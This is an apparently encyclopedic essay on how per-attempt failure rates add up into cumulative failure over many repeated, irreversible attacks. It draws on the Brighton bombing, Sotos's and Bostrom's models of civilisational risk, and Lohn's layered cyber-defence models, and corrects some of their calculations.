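# Tolerable failure rates for defences against repeated, irreversible attacks

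## What one attempt's failure rate means over many attempts

People who run a defence against deliberate attack, such as a spam filter, a hotel bag search or the screening of orders for dangerous biological material, usually describe it by the share of attempts it stops. The chance that the defence holds for a year or a century also depends on the number of attempts, because attackers can try again and many of them can try in the same period. A short probability calculation combines the two. Researchers have used it in computer security and in estimates of how long a civilisation with advanced biotechnology might last, and more recently to ask what happens if artificial intelligence (AI) multiplies both attacks and defences.

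### Attempts, attackers and kinds of harm

An *attempt* is one try by one attacker to get past the whole defence. The *attacker* can be a person, a group, a state or, conceivably, an AI system. On 12 October 1984 a bomb exploded in the Grand Hotel in Brighton, where Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, was staying with most of her cabinet for their party's conference. The attacker was the Provisional Irish Republican Army (IRA), a paramilitary group fighting to end British rule in Northern Ireland. *The Iron Lady and the IRA* (McIntyre, 2024) recounts that the attempt began a month earlier, when an IRA member hid a time bomb under a bathtub five floors above Thatcher's suite. Thatcher escaped, but the bomb killed five other people and injured thirty-four.

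The defence against that attempt narrowly kept the prime minister alive but did not keep everyone in the hotel alive, so whether it failed depends on whom it was meant to protect. A failure rate therefore has no meaning until someone defines which outcome counts as failure. Given that definition, the *per-attempt failure rate*, written p, is the chance that one attempt gets past the whole defence. A defence that stops 99.9% of attempts has a p of 0.001.

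*Irreversible harm* is harm that no later effort can undo, such as the five deaths. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) describes a much larger case, in which an organism preserved in a laboratory caused a worldwide pandemic in the late 1970s and its descendants circulated in the human population for 30 years. Sotos cites this as a precedent for what can escape from a laboratory, not as an attack, but it shows a release that nobody could reverse.

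*Recoverable harm* is harm that someone can repair with some resources and in a finite time. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2025) describes defenders who discover an intruder in a computer network and restore their defences by resetting passwords, reconfiguring permissions and patching software. The same intrusion can also do irreversible harm, such as the theft of a secret, which a new password cannot undo. Defences against recoverable harm should be judged by whether damage occurs faster than it can be repaired. When the harm is irreversible, the first successful attack settles the outcome, so the relevant measure is the probability that any attack ever succeeds.

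A *defensive AI service* is an AI system with a bounded protective task, such as investigating security alerts. The term "service" follows Drexler, who proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) thinking of advanced AI as many services that perform tasks rather than as one agent with its own goals. Human analysts can investigate only so many false alarms, which limits how sensitive defenders can make their detectors. Lohn suggests that defenders can make detectors more sensitive if AI reduces the burden of those investigations.

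### "Lucky once"

The saying that an attacker needs to be lucky only once, while the defender has to be lucky every time, comes from the IRA's statement claiming responsibility for the Brighton bombing. The statement, issued later on the day of the attack, included the words "we only have to be lucky once. You will have to be lucky always". McIntyre takes the text from a 2001 book by Taylor, and the republican newspaper An Phoblacht (2016) prints the same wording. An Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Thatcher, IRA Trade Barbs as Tories Meet in Brighton* (1988), had already quoted the first half four years after the attack.

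The defenders had already conceded, in effect, that p was above zero and would stay there. In the next day's Financial Times, *IRA bomb kills 3 at Brighton* (Riddell, Brown and Wood, 1984) reported the home secretary, Leon Brittan, as saying that there was no way to guarantee total security. The chief constable of Sussex, Roger Birch, said that the police could not possibly search everyone going in and out.

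The IRA's line is logically correct for any p above zero, but it leaves out how many tries the attacker gets, which we need to know to judge how much the asymmetry matters. An attacker with a one-in-a-thousand chance on each try and only two tries will very probably never succeed.

### The cumulative failure probability

Suppose that N independent attempts occur in the period of interest, each with the same chance p of getting through. Lohn (2019) derives the consequence of these assumptions in *Defense in Depth*, a paper on layered computer defences.

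He starts one level down, with the layers. If an attempt has to get past n layers and each layer independently fails to stop it with probability q, the attempt succeeds with probability q^n, and this is the p of the whole defence. Three layers that each let through one attempt in ten give a p of 0.001. A single attempt then fails with probability 1 − p. Independent chances multiply, so all N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N. In every other case at least one gets through, which gives the *cumulative failure probability*:

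1 − (1 − p)^N

A defence that stops 99.9% of attempts has a 1.0% chance of failing at least once over 10 attempts. That chance rises to 9.5% over 100 attempts and 63% over 1,000, since 0.999^1,000 is about 0.37. Over 10,000 attempts, the chance that the defence never fails is roughly one in 22,000.

This defence lets through an average of one attack per 1,000 attempts, but the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 63% rather than 100% because some runs have several successes and others have none. In about 37% of such runs nothing gets through, in another 37% exactly one attempt does, and in the remaining 26% two or more do. Multiple breaches are worse than one when the harm is recoverable, but no worse when it is irreversible, because the first breach has already caused the full harm.

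When Np is far below 1, the cumulative failure probability is roughly Np, because the expansion of (1 − p)^N begins 1 − Np and the remaining terms are too small to matter. With p at 0.001, this approximation gives 10% for 100 attempts, where the exact figure is 9.5%. At 1,000 attempts it gives 100% and is no longer usable as an estimate, although Np is never lower than the true probability.

Sotos applies the same arithmetic to the end of a technical civilisation. In his model, E entities each control a means of ending it, each has a probability P per year of triggering that means, and the first use ends the civilisation. The chance of surviving y years is then (1 − P)^(Ey), with Ey replacing N. P covers both deliberate use and accidents, and the model assumes the technology always works once triggered, so P is not exactly a defence's failure rate. The median survival time is about 0.7/(E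 × P) years, and the cumulative risk reaches 5% in between a thirteenth and a fourteenth of that time.

This last ratio deserves more attention than the median. The 99.9% defence has a 50% chance of having failed after 693 attempts, but it already has about a 1% chance of having failed after ten.

### The failure budget

Whoever answers for a defence can also work backwards. They first decide on the highest cumulative failure probability that they will accept over a stated period. This is the *failure budget*, B. They then ask what p would keep them inside it. If 1 − (1 − p)^N may not exceed B, then (1 − p)^N may not fall below 1 − B, and taking the N-th root of both sides gives

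p ≤ 1 − (1 − B)^(1/N)

which for small B is roughly B/N. Lohn has the same expression with an extra root for the number of layers, and with a single layer the two are identical. The shortcut is slightly stricter than the exact limit (for 1,000 attempts and a 1% budget, 1.000 against 1.005 in 100,000), so a defender who uses it errs on the safe side.

N is the number of attackers, times the attempts each makes per year, times the number of years. The table calculates N for some round numbers, which illustrate the scaling and are not estimates of any real threat.

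| Attackers | Attempts per attacker per year | Years | N | Tolerable p, 1% budget | Tolerable p, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 10^-4 | 10^-3 |
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 10^-5 | 10^-4 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 100,000 | 10^-7 | 10^-6 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 1 million | 10^-8 | 10^-7 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 1 billion | 10^-11 | 10^-10 |
| 1 million | 100 | 10 | 1 billion | 10^-11 | 10^-10 |

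With a 1% budget, a thousand attempts allow a failure rate of about one in 100,000, a million allow one in 100 million, and a billion allow one in 100 billion. The defence that stops 99.9% of attempts fails a hundred times too often for a thousand attempts and a hundred million times too often for a billion. Being more tolerant does not help much, because a tenfold larger budget allows a tenfold larger p, but a tenfold increase in attempts cancels the gain. Only the total number of attempts matters, however they are distributed. In the last two rows, ten thousand attackers who each try 1,000 times a year for a century require the same defence as a million who each try 100 times a year for a decade.

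A limit on the chance of failure also has to specify the period it covers. A defence with a 1% chance of failing each year has a 63% chance of failing at least once in a century. To keep the chance of failure over the whole century within 1%, the yearly chance could be only about 0.01%.

### What the formula takes for granted

People who disagree about whether defences can hold against repeated, irreversible attacks accept the algebra but dispute whether the formula's conditions are met. They disagree about whether p stays fixed, whether anyone knows N, and whether attempts are independent.

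The first condition looks doubtful at Brighton. According to Birch, security planning in 1984 had concentrated on a lobby by striking miners rather than on a terrorist attack. When Thatcher's party returned to the town in 1988, the Los Angeles Times reported a ban on civil flights overhead, a Royal Navy destroyer offshore and more than 1,500 police officers. The IRA had vowed to kill her but never did. One case is not enough to estimate p, but it would be odd to assume that p was the same in both years. The failure rate can also rise. Lohn's 2025 paper considers attackers who learn from their failures. In the extreme case, each defence holds against the first probe, is certain to fail against the second and then stays broken, so ten defences are gone after twenty attempts.

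Even if p is constant over time, it may vary between attackers or be unknown, and these two situations have opposite effects on the chance of survival. Sotos argues that a model with a spread of values around the average would show lower chances of survival than his own. This is true if p varies between attackers, but not if all attempts share one unknown p. His example is of the first kind, since a single entity certain to use its weapon ends the civilisation, however restrained the rest are. For the second kind, suppose p is equally likely to be zero or 0.002. The average is still 0.001, but the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 43% rather than 63%, because in half the cases the defence never fails.

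The number of attempts, N, is hard to estimate because there is no full count of attackers, and for irreversible harm the relevant period may have no end date. Since the tolerable p is roughly B/N, an estimate of N that is a thousand times too low makes the target for p a thousand times too high. In Sotos's model, 1% annual growth in the number of entities able to end civilisation cuts the median survival time from 600 years to about 190.

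The formula's remaining assumption is that attempts are independent, and Lohn points out that today's highly scaled cyberattacks mostly are not. A worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) tries the same technique each time, so a target's defences will typically stop every copy if they stop one. If 1,000 perfect copies of an attack each have a 0.1% chance of working, the average number of successes is still one, but there is a 0.1% chance that all thousand get through and a 99.9% chance that none does. The cumulative failure probability is therefore 0.1%, not the 63% the formula gives. Lohn expects AI to bring originality at scale, i.e. large numbers of attempts that differ from one another, which would push the real figure back up towards the formula's.

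Even if the attempts are not independent, the cumulative failure probability cannot exceed the sum of the individual failure probabilities. A defence whose true average p over the whole period is B/N therefore stays within its budget, though it may be far stronger than necessary. For example, a 1% budget allows a p of 1% against 1,000 perfect copies of one attempt, which all succeed or fail together, but only about 0.001% against 1,000 independent attempts.

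## The case that any constant failure rate ends in catastrophe

A defence that fails with a fixed probability p above zero on each attempt will eventually fail if independent attempts never stop, because its chance of surviving N attempts, (1 − p)^N, shrinks towards zero as N grows. Some writers conclude that defence alone is hopeless when the harm is irreversible and many people can attempt it. On this view, societies would have to prevent the attempts, either by keeping the means out of most people's hands or by stopping people before they act. The mathematics is sound, but the view also relies on claims about people and technology that are much harder to check.

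### Repeated exposure to ruin

In probability theory and insurance, an unrecoverable loss is called *ruin*. The usual example is a gambler who loses his whole fortune and cannot keep playing. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, describe how sensible-looking decisions can lead to ruin. Someone accepts a tiny risk of ruin as a one-off, survives, and then accepts another for the same reasons. The probability of ruin approaches 1 as these exposures accumulate. With a risk of one in ten thousand per exposure, the example they give, it passes 50% after about 6,900 exposures and 99% after about 46,000.

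They infer that we must treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable". This goes further than the theorem. A risk of one in ten thousand per year adds up to only 1% over a century, which some people would accept as a failure budget. The theorem also assumes that the risk persists. A risk that starts at one in ten thousand and halves with each exposure never adds up to more than two in ten thousand. How worried we should be therefore depends on how many exposures are coming and how soon, which depends on how many people have the means to attack.

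### Easy nukes and the apocalyptic residual

Making an atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough.

In this "easy nukes" scenario the physicist Leo Szilard, who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, realises the danger and tries to keep the discovery secret. He can persuade his colleagues to stop publishing only by telling them why, which spreads the idea further. A government could ban nuclear physics, but the physicists who lost their jobs would speculate about the reason, and scientists abroad would make the discovery independently. It could confiscate glass, but pieces would remain scattered across the landscape for a long time.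 Meanwhile nihilists, extortionists and people acting out of curiosity would destroy many cities.

Bostrom uses the term *apocalyptic residual* for actors who would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Even certain punishment does not deter them. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, which would mean more than 8,000 of today's roughly 8 billion people. A randomly chosen person is very unlikely to be one of them, but if everyone had the means to destroy civilisation, somebody would almost certainly use those means. Bostrom gives the general rule in a footnote. It is the cumulative failure formula with actors in place of attempts.

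His *vulnerable world hypothesis* generalises from this case. He pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. According to the hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, no mechanism reliably solves coordination problems between states, and people's motives vary widely enough to include an "apocalyptic residual" who would act to destroy civilisation. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's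 population, or a fall of more than 50% in world output that lasts over a decade. This threshold is well short of extinction, so civilisation could eventually recover from some of the outcomes he counts.

Ease of use and destructiveness can substitute for each other. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, Bostrom thinks most cities might survive. If the same five people could spend that year making an organism that kills billions from a single release, he expects civilisation would probably last only a few years. The bombs would threaten civilisation only if many attacks succeeded, whereas one successful release of the organism would be enough.

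### Why Bostrom turns to prevention

Bostrom allows that defence can work, and says a period of vulnerability ends once some technology makes it reasonably affordable to stop the attacks from causing unacceptable damage. He is concerned about cases where protection is much harder to develop than the weapon, or where destruction keeps its advantage however far technology advances.

For such cases he finds each alternative too weak. Halting technological development altogether would require stopping almost all invention everywhere, which he regards as a catastrophe in itself. Secrecy does not prevent rediscovery. Restricting materials is useless if they are already everywhere. He does favour slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, but if the imbalance between them is permanent, this only buys time.

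Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who want to cause such harm (the apocalyptic residual) would cut the risk from technologies like easy nukes by only 5% or 10%. The reduction is small because nobody knows how many such people a future weapon would require. Suppose the required number could be anywhere from one to 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely, and the residual contains 8,000 people. Halving the residual helps only if the required number is between 4,000 and 8,000. That interval covers about 0.3 of one of the four tenfold ranges, so its probability is about 7.5%.

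This leaves two remedies. *Preventive policing* is the capacity to intercept, with extremely high reliability, anyone who begins preparing an act of mass destruction. *Global governance* is also needed because one state that declined to monitor its citizens would expose everyone else. Bostrom illustrates how intensive the monitoring might have to be with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI algorithms classify what the wearer is doing, and officers review suspicious activity. He argues that the capacity would have to exist before a dangerous discovery is made, because the system would take years to build and the discovery might spread within hours or days.

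Preventive policing, however, is another defence, applied earlier, and it has its own failure rate. The harder the case is for defence, the closer to perfect the surveillance has to be. If 8,000 people each make one attempt and any success is irreversible for civilisation as a whole, the police can miss only about one attempt in 800,000 to keep the total risk to 1%. If each success destroys one city instead, police who miss one attempt in a hundred would let 80 cities be destroyed, which would be horrific, but civilisation might survive.

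Restricting access instead reduces the number of attempts. Bostrom suggests, for example, background checks for staff in some biological laboratories, and a few closely monitored companies that synthesise DNA as a service so that customers need not own the machines. He considers these measures a sensible start, but warns that they cover only some scenarios and may protect us only for a while.

His conclusion is conditional. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, although he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He also declines to judge whether greater surveillance and global governance would be desirable overall.

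### How long Sotos's model gives us

Bostrom's hypothesis has no timescale, but Sotos's model of E entities, each with a yearly probability P of ending civilisation, supplies one for biotechnology. Setting its survival probability, (1 − P)^(Ey), equal to one half and taking logarithms gives the median:

y = ln 2 / (−E × ln(1 − P))

For small P, −ln(1 − P) is almost exactly P, and ln 2 is about 0.69, hence the shortcut of 0.7/(E × P).

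Sotos bases E on PubMed, an index of biomedical papers. He counts 1,555,661 authors, of whom 179,765 had five or more papers. With the smaller group as E and a P of one in ten million per year, the yearly risk to civilisation is about 1.8% and the median survival time is about 39 years. The table shows how the result changes with the inputs.

| People with the means (E) | Yearly probability for each (P) | Median survival | Chance of the end within a century |
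|---|---|---|---|
| 1,555,661 | 10^-7 | 4.5 years | almost 100% |
| 1,555,661 | 10^-8 | 45 years | 79% |
| 179,765 | 10^-7 | 39 years | 83% |
| 179,765 | 10^-8 | 386 years | 16% |
| 1,000 | 10^-7 | 6,900 years | 1% |

The last row puts the argument for restricting access in numbers. If each person's P is one in ten million and nothing stops an attack once it has begun, only about a thousand people in the world can have the means to attack if the risk is to stay at 1% per century.

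Sotos wants to explain why we see no sign of other civilisations, known as the Fermi paradox. The number of surviving civilisations halves with each median survival time, so after 80 halvings only about one in 10^24 is left. With a median of 39 years, this takes about 3,100 years. He considers this fast and severe enough to be the "Great Filter", the economist Robin Hanson's term for whatever prevents lifeless matter from developing into civilisations that spread visibly through space.

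Cooper (2013), in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox*, had already argued that civilisations destroy themselves when some individual uses biotechnology to design a pathogen that kills everyone. His model gives a mean lifetime of 8,000 years, compared with about 56 years in Sotos's case with a 39-year median (the mean is longer than the median because a few civilisations last a very long time). The two figures are not comparable because, by Sotos's summary, a single release in Cooper's calculation kills about half the population without ending civilisation, whereas in Sotos's model the first release ends it. Much of the disagreement may therefore be about how much harm one successful attack does rather than how often people try.

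### What the estimate assumes

Both inputs are uncertain. Publishing five papers is a crude proxy for being able to make a civilisation-ending organism, and it may be that none of the 179,765 authors can currently make one. P is even less certain, because nobody has ended a civilisation this way and we have no record to estimate it from. A tenfold error in P changes the median tenfold, so I would read the table as a set of conditional statements and put little weight on any single row.

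Sotos also holds E constant. In an unfinished draft, *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe*, Shovelain and Turchin (2018) call this assumption unfounded because technology tends to become cheaper and reach more people. They start with 100 groups that each have a one in 100,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe. If the number of groups stays the same, the cumulative probability of catastrophe takes about a century to reach 10% and about 3,000 years to reach 95%. They then let the number of groups grow exponentially and conclude that nearly all the risk falls within one "dangerous decade".

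Their figures for the growing case overstate how fast the risk accumulates, because they multiply the final number of groups by the whole length of the period, as though all the groups had been there from the start. Adding up the exposure as the number of groups grows, doubling every two years, still gives a similar pattern. The cumulative probability reaches 10% after about ten and a half years, 50% after sixteen and 95% after twenty. Access to the relevant technology may not double that fast, but if it widens, dropping the assumption of constant E makes Sotos's conclusion more pessimistic.

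The assumption that the technology never fails once triggered has the opposite effect, because it sets the per-attempt failure rate of every defence at 100%. In the 39-year case, the expected number of attempts over a century is only 1.8. Vaccines, protective equipment, quarantine or technical failure would have to stop about 99.4% of these attempts to keep the risk for the century near 1%. That is demanding, but far less so than the failure rate of one in 100 billion that a billion attempts would require. The short survival time in this example comes from having no defence, so it cannot by itself show that a good defence would be inadequate.

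If Sotos's figures are right, defences would have to catch up with the weapon quickly. At a risk of 1.8% per year, the cumulative risk exceeds a 1% failure budget in less than seven months. The chance that civilisation has already ended is 16% if the defence arrives ten years after the weapon, and 42% if it arrives after thirty years. This is a strong argument against waiting until the threat is obvious to develop a defence. The argument is weaker if defences that also work on unfamiliar pathogens are already in place, or if few people are able to attempt such an attack at first.

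### Whether small groups are becoming more destructive

The argument depends on individuals or small groups acquiring the means to end civilisation. Hanson is sceptical of this in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a November 2018 reply to Bostrom on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias. He writes that many people in technology say it is becoming easier for small groups to do great damage with bombs, germs or computer attacks, but that he has yet to see a data series showing this trend. He later added a comment by the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had looked at an index of weapon lethality and found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do. Total lethality rises steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but nuclear weapons are about as lethal per dollar as the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons need large support teams.

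This is a good objection to the claim that the danger is already rising steadily. It is a weaker objection to the possibility of a sudden discovery, because data from the world of easy nukes would also have looked flat until Szilard's discovery. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) gives an example that does not require different laws of physics. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains, each covered in a thin inert coating. Fire is practically unknown there. Once its inhabitants understand enough chemistry to make some oxygen and an intense spark, one of them could start a fire that spreads across the planet. Nielsen has done only basic checks of the chemistry, but the example makes it plausible that a civilisation could be vulnerable for a long time without suspecting it.

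This reply to Hanson works equally well whatever the data look like, which is a weakness. Nielsen acknowledges that the vulnerable world hypothesis is not empirically testable in the usual sense. He contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that we are extremely unlikely to reach capabilities that make the end of civilisation near-inevitable, even without much stronger policing or governance. He treats the two as ends of a continuum, and thinks people's positions on it depend heavily on intuitions from their own field of expertise. I see no good way to turn these intuitions into a value for E or P.

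Nielsen also points out that a technology's destructive power depends on the society around it. Fire is far less dangerous in a society with fire-retardant materials, firefighters and building laws, and a pathogen's effects depend on the population's immunity. A black ball in one society might therefore be a grey one in another, which gives defence a larger role than the urn metaphor suggests.

### Surveillance as a source of irreversible harm

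Hanson also complains that Bostrom looks for new advantages of stronger governance without looking equally hard for new disadvantages. He cites the legal saying that "bad cases make bad law". It may be very hard to weigh extreme, unlikely scenarios that call for more governance against those that call for less.

One scenario of the latter kind is permanent tyranny. Bostrom himself warns that a world government captured by a pernicious ideology might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way, and that even a surveillance system kept on standby could make oppression more likely. If nobody could undo such a regime, the harm would be irreversible, and the arithmetic of repeated exposure would apply to it too. A surveillance system with a 0.1% chance per year of becoming a permanent tyranny has a 9.5% chance of doing so within a century.

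Suppose, generously, that the system prevents every attack, and that permanent tyranny is exactly as bad as the end of civilisation. Accepting the system's 0.1% yearly risk of tyranny would then be better than accepting the 1.8% yearly risk from attacks in Sotos's 39-year case. But if P were a thousand times lower, the yearly risk from attacks would be about 0.0018%, and the system would be more than fifty times as dangerous as the attacks it prevents. We cannot use the ruin argument to determine which of these situations we are in, because there is a risk of ruin with or without the system.

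Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, adds that surveillance might increase the number of attackers. He objects to treating the apocalyptic residual as a fixed list of people and proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of them. The effect is named after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution and later invites an alien civilisation to invade Earth. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which expanding surveillance gradually creates totalitarianism, this radicalises more people, and the larger residual makes civilisation more vulnerable.

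A novel is weak evidence for the size of such an effect, and Ćirković offers no estimate. If surveillance intercepts a share s of attempts and multiplies the number of attempts by m, the number that get through is multiplied by m(1 − s), so surveillance backfires when m(1 − s) exceeds 1. A system that intercepts 99% of attempts backfires only if it increases their number more than a hundredfold, while one that intercepts 20% backfires if attempts rise by more than a quarter. Ćirković's worry is therefore most serious for surveillance that is oppressive enough to radicalise people but not yet effective enough to stop them, and a society building a panopticon gradually could spend a long time in that position.

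His alternatives are to map the space of possible technologies, so that researchers can identify black balls before drawing them, and to deradicalise potential attackers. He presents both as additions to Bostrom's proposals. I think the mapping carries its own risk, since a detailed map of civilisation-ending technologies would also help the apocalyptic residual.

Nielsen calls Bostrom's remedy extreme and suspects that there are other solutions, but he does not want to dismiss surveillance without considering it. He asks whether we could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect and suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's. By "provable" he means very strong guarantees, with mathematical proofs only where appropriate. He is encouraged by how little has been tried. Most existing surveillance systems have little outside oversight,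 rarely divide the work among actors with different motives, and often face no effective competition. He proposes this as research and does not claim to have a design.

Bostrom similarly suggests a system that can operate only with permission from several independent parties and that reveals only the information needed for a particular decision. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might reduce the risk of totalitarianism by pre-empting a worse one that a frightened government would launch in a crisis. That seems right if the crisis is coming anyway, but otherwise the project creates a risk we could have avoided. This argument too therefore depends on how likely the vulnerable world hypothesis is to be true.

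Narrower controls on access are easier to justify. Screening the staff of a few laboratories or the customers of DNA synthesis companies reduces E without making everyone wear a camera, and it would be much less useful to a would-be tyrant. Such controls can work for as long as the dangerous step requires scarce equipment or uncommon skill, but they would not have prevented an attack that needed only glass, metal and batteries.

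## The case that layers and falling failure rates can hold

Defenders can keep the cumulative failure probability low without a perfect barrier. Withstanding millions of attempts requires a per-attempt failure rate far below what any single safeguard is likely to reach, but several mediocre safeguards in a row can reach it if they fail independently, because their failure rates then multiply. Defenders can also keep improving their safeguards. The argument that failure is eventually certain assumes a constant failure rate, so it does not apply if the rate falls fast enough. Both replies are as mathematically sound as that argument, but like it they depend on facts about the world, such as how quickly attackers learn and what would make the risk fall.

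### What an extra layer buys

Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in computer conflict and nine that defenders do. One argument on the attackers' side is that they need only one success. One on the defenders' side is that attackers must penetrate every defence. These two arguments correspond to the two exponents in the formula for a layered defence, where N is the number of attempts, n the number of layers and q the chance that one layer fails to stop an attempt:

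1 − (1 − q^n)^N

For a small failure budget B, the defence stays within budget as long as N is below roughly B/q^n. Each added layer therefore multiplies the number of attempts that the defence can withstand by 1/q, and attackers have to multiply their attempts by the same factor to keep up.

In his other 2025 paper, on attacks at large scale, Lohn gives an example with very weak layers. Five attackers each make one attempt against ten layers, and the defender wants the chance of a breach to be 0.001. Each attempt can then have a success probability of about 0.0002. The tenth root of 0.0002 is about 0.43, so each layer can fail 43% of the time. To keep the same 0.001 chance of a breach, the defender would need 27 of these layers against five million attackers and 35 against five billion.

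Solving the formula for n gives approximately

n ≥ ln(N/B) / ln(1/q)

The table applies this to a 1% failure budget.

| Layer failure rate (q) | Layers for 1,000 attempts | Layers for 1 million | Layers for 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 10% | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| 50% | 17 | 27 | 37 |
| 90% | 110 | 175 | 241 |

A defender can offset a large increase in attempts with a few extra layers, but needs many more if each layer becomes weaker. A defender with eight layers that each fail 10% of the time needs only three more to keep the overall risk the same if attempts rise from a million to a billion. If attackers instead get better at beating each layer, so that each fails 50% of the time, the same defender needs 19 more. Lohn noted this contrast in 2019 and took comfort from how few layers are needed to offset more attempts. The effect of weaker layers is less comforting, because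 AI could improve attacks as well as multiply them.

Defenders must also choose between a few strong layers and many weak ones. Lohn (2019) assumes that a layer's price rises steeply as its failure rate approaches that of the best product available, and the cheapest adequate defence in his example has a modest number of medium-strength layers. Suppose the best product is almost perfect, so that a layer's price is proportional to 1/q. The cheapest way to reach any given p is then to buy layers that each fail about 37% of the time, because that value maximises q × ln(1/q), the protection bought per unit of money. Real prices may be very different. Each layer can also slow a system down and annoy its users, which may make 30 or 40 layers impractical even if each is cheap.

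The layers also have to fail independently. A common-cause failure, in which one flaw defeats several layers at once, can leave a defender with far fewer effective layers than the number installed.

A layer that stops no one can still help by delaying attackers while the defender searches for them, which Lohn calls a *Delay* strategy. If a layer takes a time τ to break and the defender detects intruders at a rate λ, the attacker passes the layer unnoticed with probability e^(−λτ), which replaces q. When breaking a layer takes as long as detection does on average, λτ is 1 and this probability is 37%. To keep the overall chance of a breach at 0.001, the defender then needs 21 such layers against a million attempts and 35 against a trillion.

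If AI speeds up attackers and defenders equally, λτ stays the same. Attackers can fit more attempts into a year, but a few extra layers compensate. If AI makes attackers twice as fast and leaves detection unchanged, λτ halves and the number of layers has to double. Lohn thinks it is hard to predict which will happen. Some steps of an attack are difficult to speed up. A phisher has to wait for someone to fall for the message, and the network limits how fast stolen files can be moved. Defenders can also deliberately slow risky actions by requiring human approval.

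### Attackers who learn

The formula so far assumes that every attempt starts from scratch. Lohn also models attackers who keep their progress. Once such an attacker has broken a layer, it stays broken while he works on the next. If the defender notices him before he gets through the last layer, the defender repairs every broken layer and the attacker has to begin a new campaign.

Lohn's example has 15 layers. Each attempt on a layer has a 5% chance of breaking it (q = 0.05) and a 5% chance of being detected (d = 0.05). An attacker makes on average (1 − q)/q failed attempts before a layer breaks, which is 19 per layer, or 285 for all 15. The chance that all 285 go undetected is 0.95^285, or about 4.5 in ten million. With 100,000 attackers, the chance of at least one breach is 4.4%. Lohn therefore describes about 15 layers as enough for a viable defence.

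This calculation uses the average number of failed attempts as the exponent, which makes the defence look better than it is. Some attackers get through a layer after far fewer than 19 failed attempts, and they are the most likely to avoid detection. Suppose half of all attackers broke a layer with no failed attempts and the other half failed 38 times first. The average would still be 19, so the calculation would give 38% as the share of attackers who get through unnoticed. The actual share would be 57%, because all of the first half and 14% of the second would get through unnoticed.

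The following recalculation is this reference's own. It keeps Lohn's assumptions and replaces the average with the full distribution of attempts.

1. An attacker breaks a layer after exactly k failed attempts, all unnoticed, with probability q × [(1 − q)(1 − d)]^k.
2. Adding this up over every possible k gives the chance of passing the layer unnoticed, q / (1 − (1 − q)(1 − d)). With both rates at 5%, this is 0.05/0.0975, or about 0.51.
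3. The chance of passing 15 layers is 0.513^15, or about 4.5 in 100,000.
4. With 100,000 attackers, the expected number of breaches is about 4.5, and the chance that there are none is e^(−4.5), or about 1%. The defence is almost certain to fail.
5. With 21 layers the chance of a breach is 7.8%, and with 22 it is 4.1%. Restoring Lohn's figure of under 5% therefore takes about 22 layers.

An attacker's chance of passing each layer is 0.51 because each attempt is about as likely to reveal the attacker as to break the layer. A fair coin lands heads 15 times in a row about once in 33,000 tries, and 100,000 attackers get three times that many tries. Lohn's method gives a 38% chance of passing each layer instead of 51%, which grows into a hundredfold difference in the chance of passing all 15. The conclusion holds even if the attempt that breaks a layer can also reveal the attacker. In that case,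 the expected number of breaches is 2.1, the chance of at least one is 87%, and the defence needs 21 layers.

Lohn uses the relevant inequality elsewhere in the paper, where it favours the defender. Two layers that each have a q of 2% hold for 98 failed attempts on average, while one layer at 1% and another at 3% hold for 131. Giving every layer the average q is therefore cautious, because it understates the defence. But averaging over attackers with different luck overstates the defence, and by much more in this example.

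The table compares the two methods, again for 100,000 attackers.

| Defence | Chance of a breach, using the average | Chance of a breach, full distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 15 layers, q = 5%, d = 5% | 4.4% | 99% |
| 22 layers, q = 5%, d = 5% | 0.005% | 4.1% |
| 30 layers, q = 5%, d = 5% | 0.000002% | 0.02% |
| 15 layers, q = 5%, d = 10% | 0.0000009% | 1.2% |
| 15 layers, q = 2.5%, d = 5% | 0.0000009% | 0.9% |

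Lohn's main claim about scaling holds, although his number of layers does not. Each extra layer multiplies the number of attackers the defence can withstand by about 1.95, rather than the 2.65 that the average would suggest. A millionfold increase in attackers therefore takes 21 more layers instead of 15.

His companion claim, that better detection or harder layers can each offset exponential growth in attackers, needs weakening. The number of attackers that the defence can withstand is proportional to

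(1 + d(1 − q)/q)^n

This is exponential in n but grows only as a power of the ratio between d and q. With 15 layers, doubling the detection rate still cuts the chance of a breach from 99% to about 1%, though that is far higher than the one in 100 million that Lohn reports.

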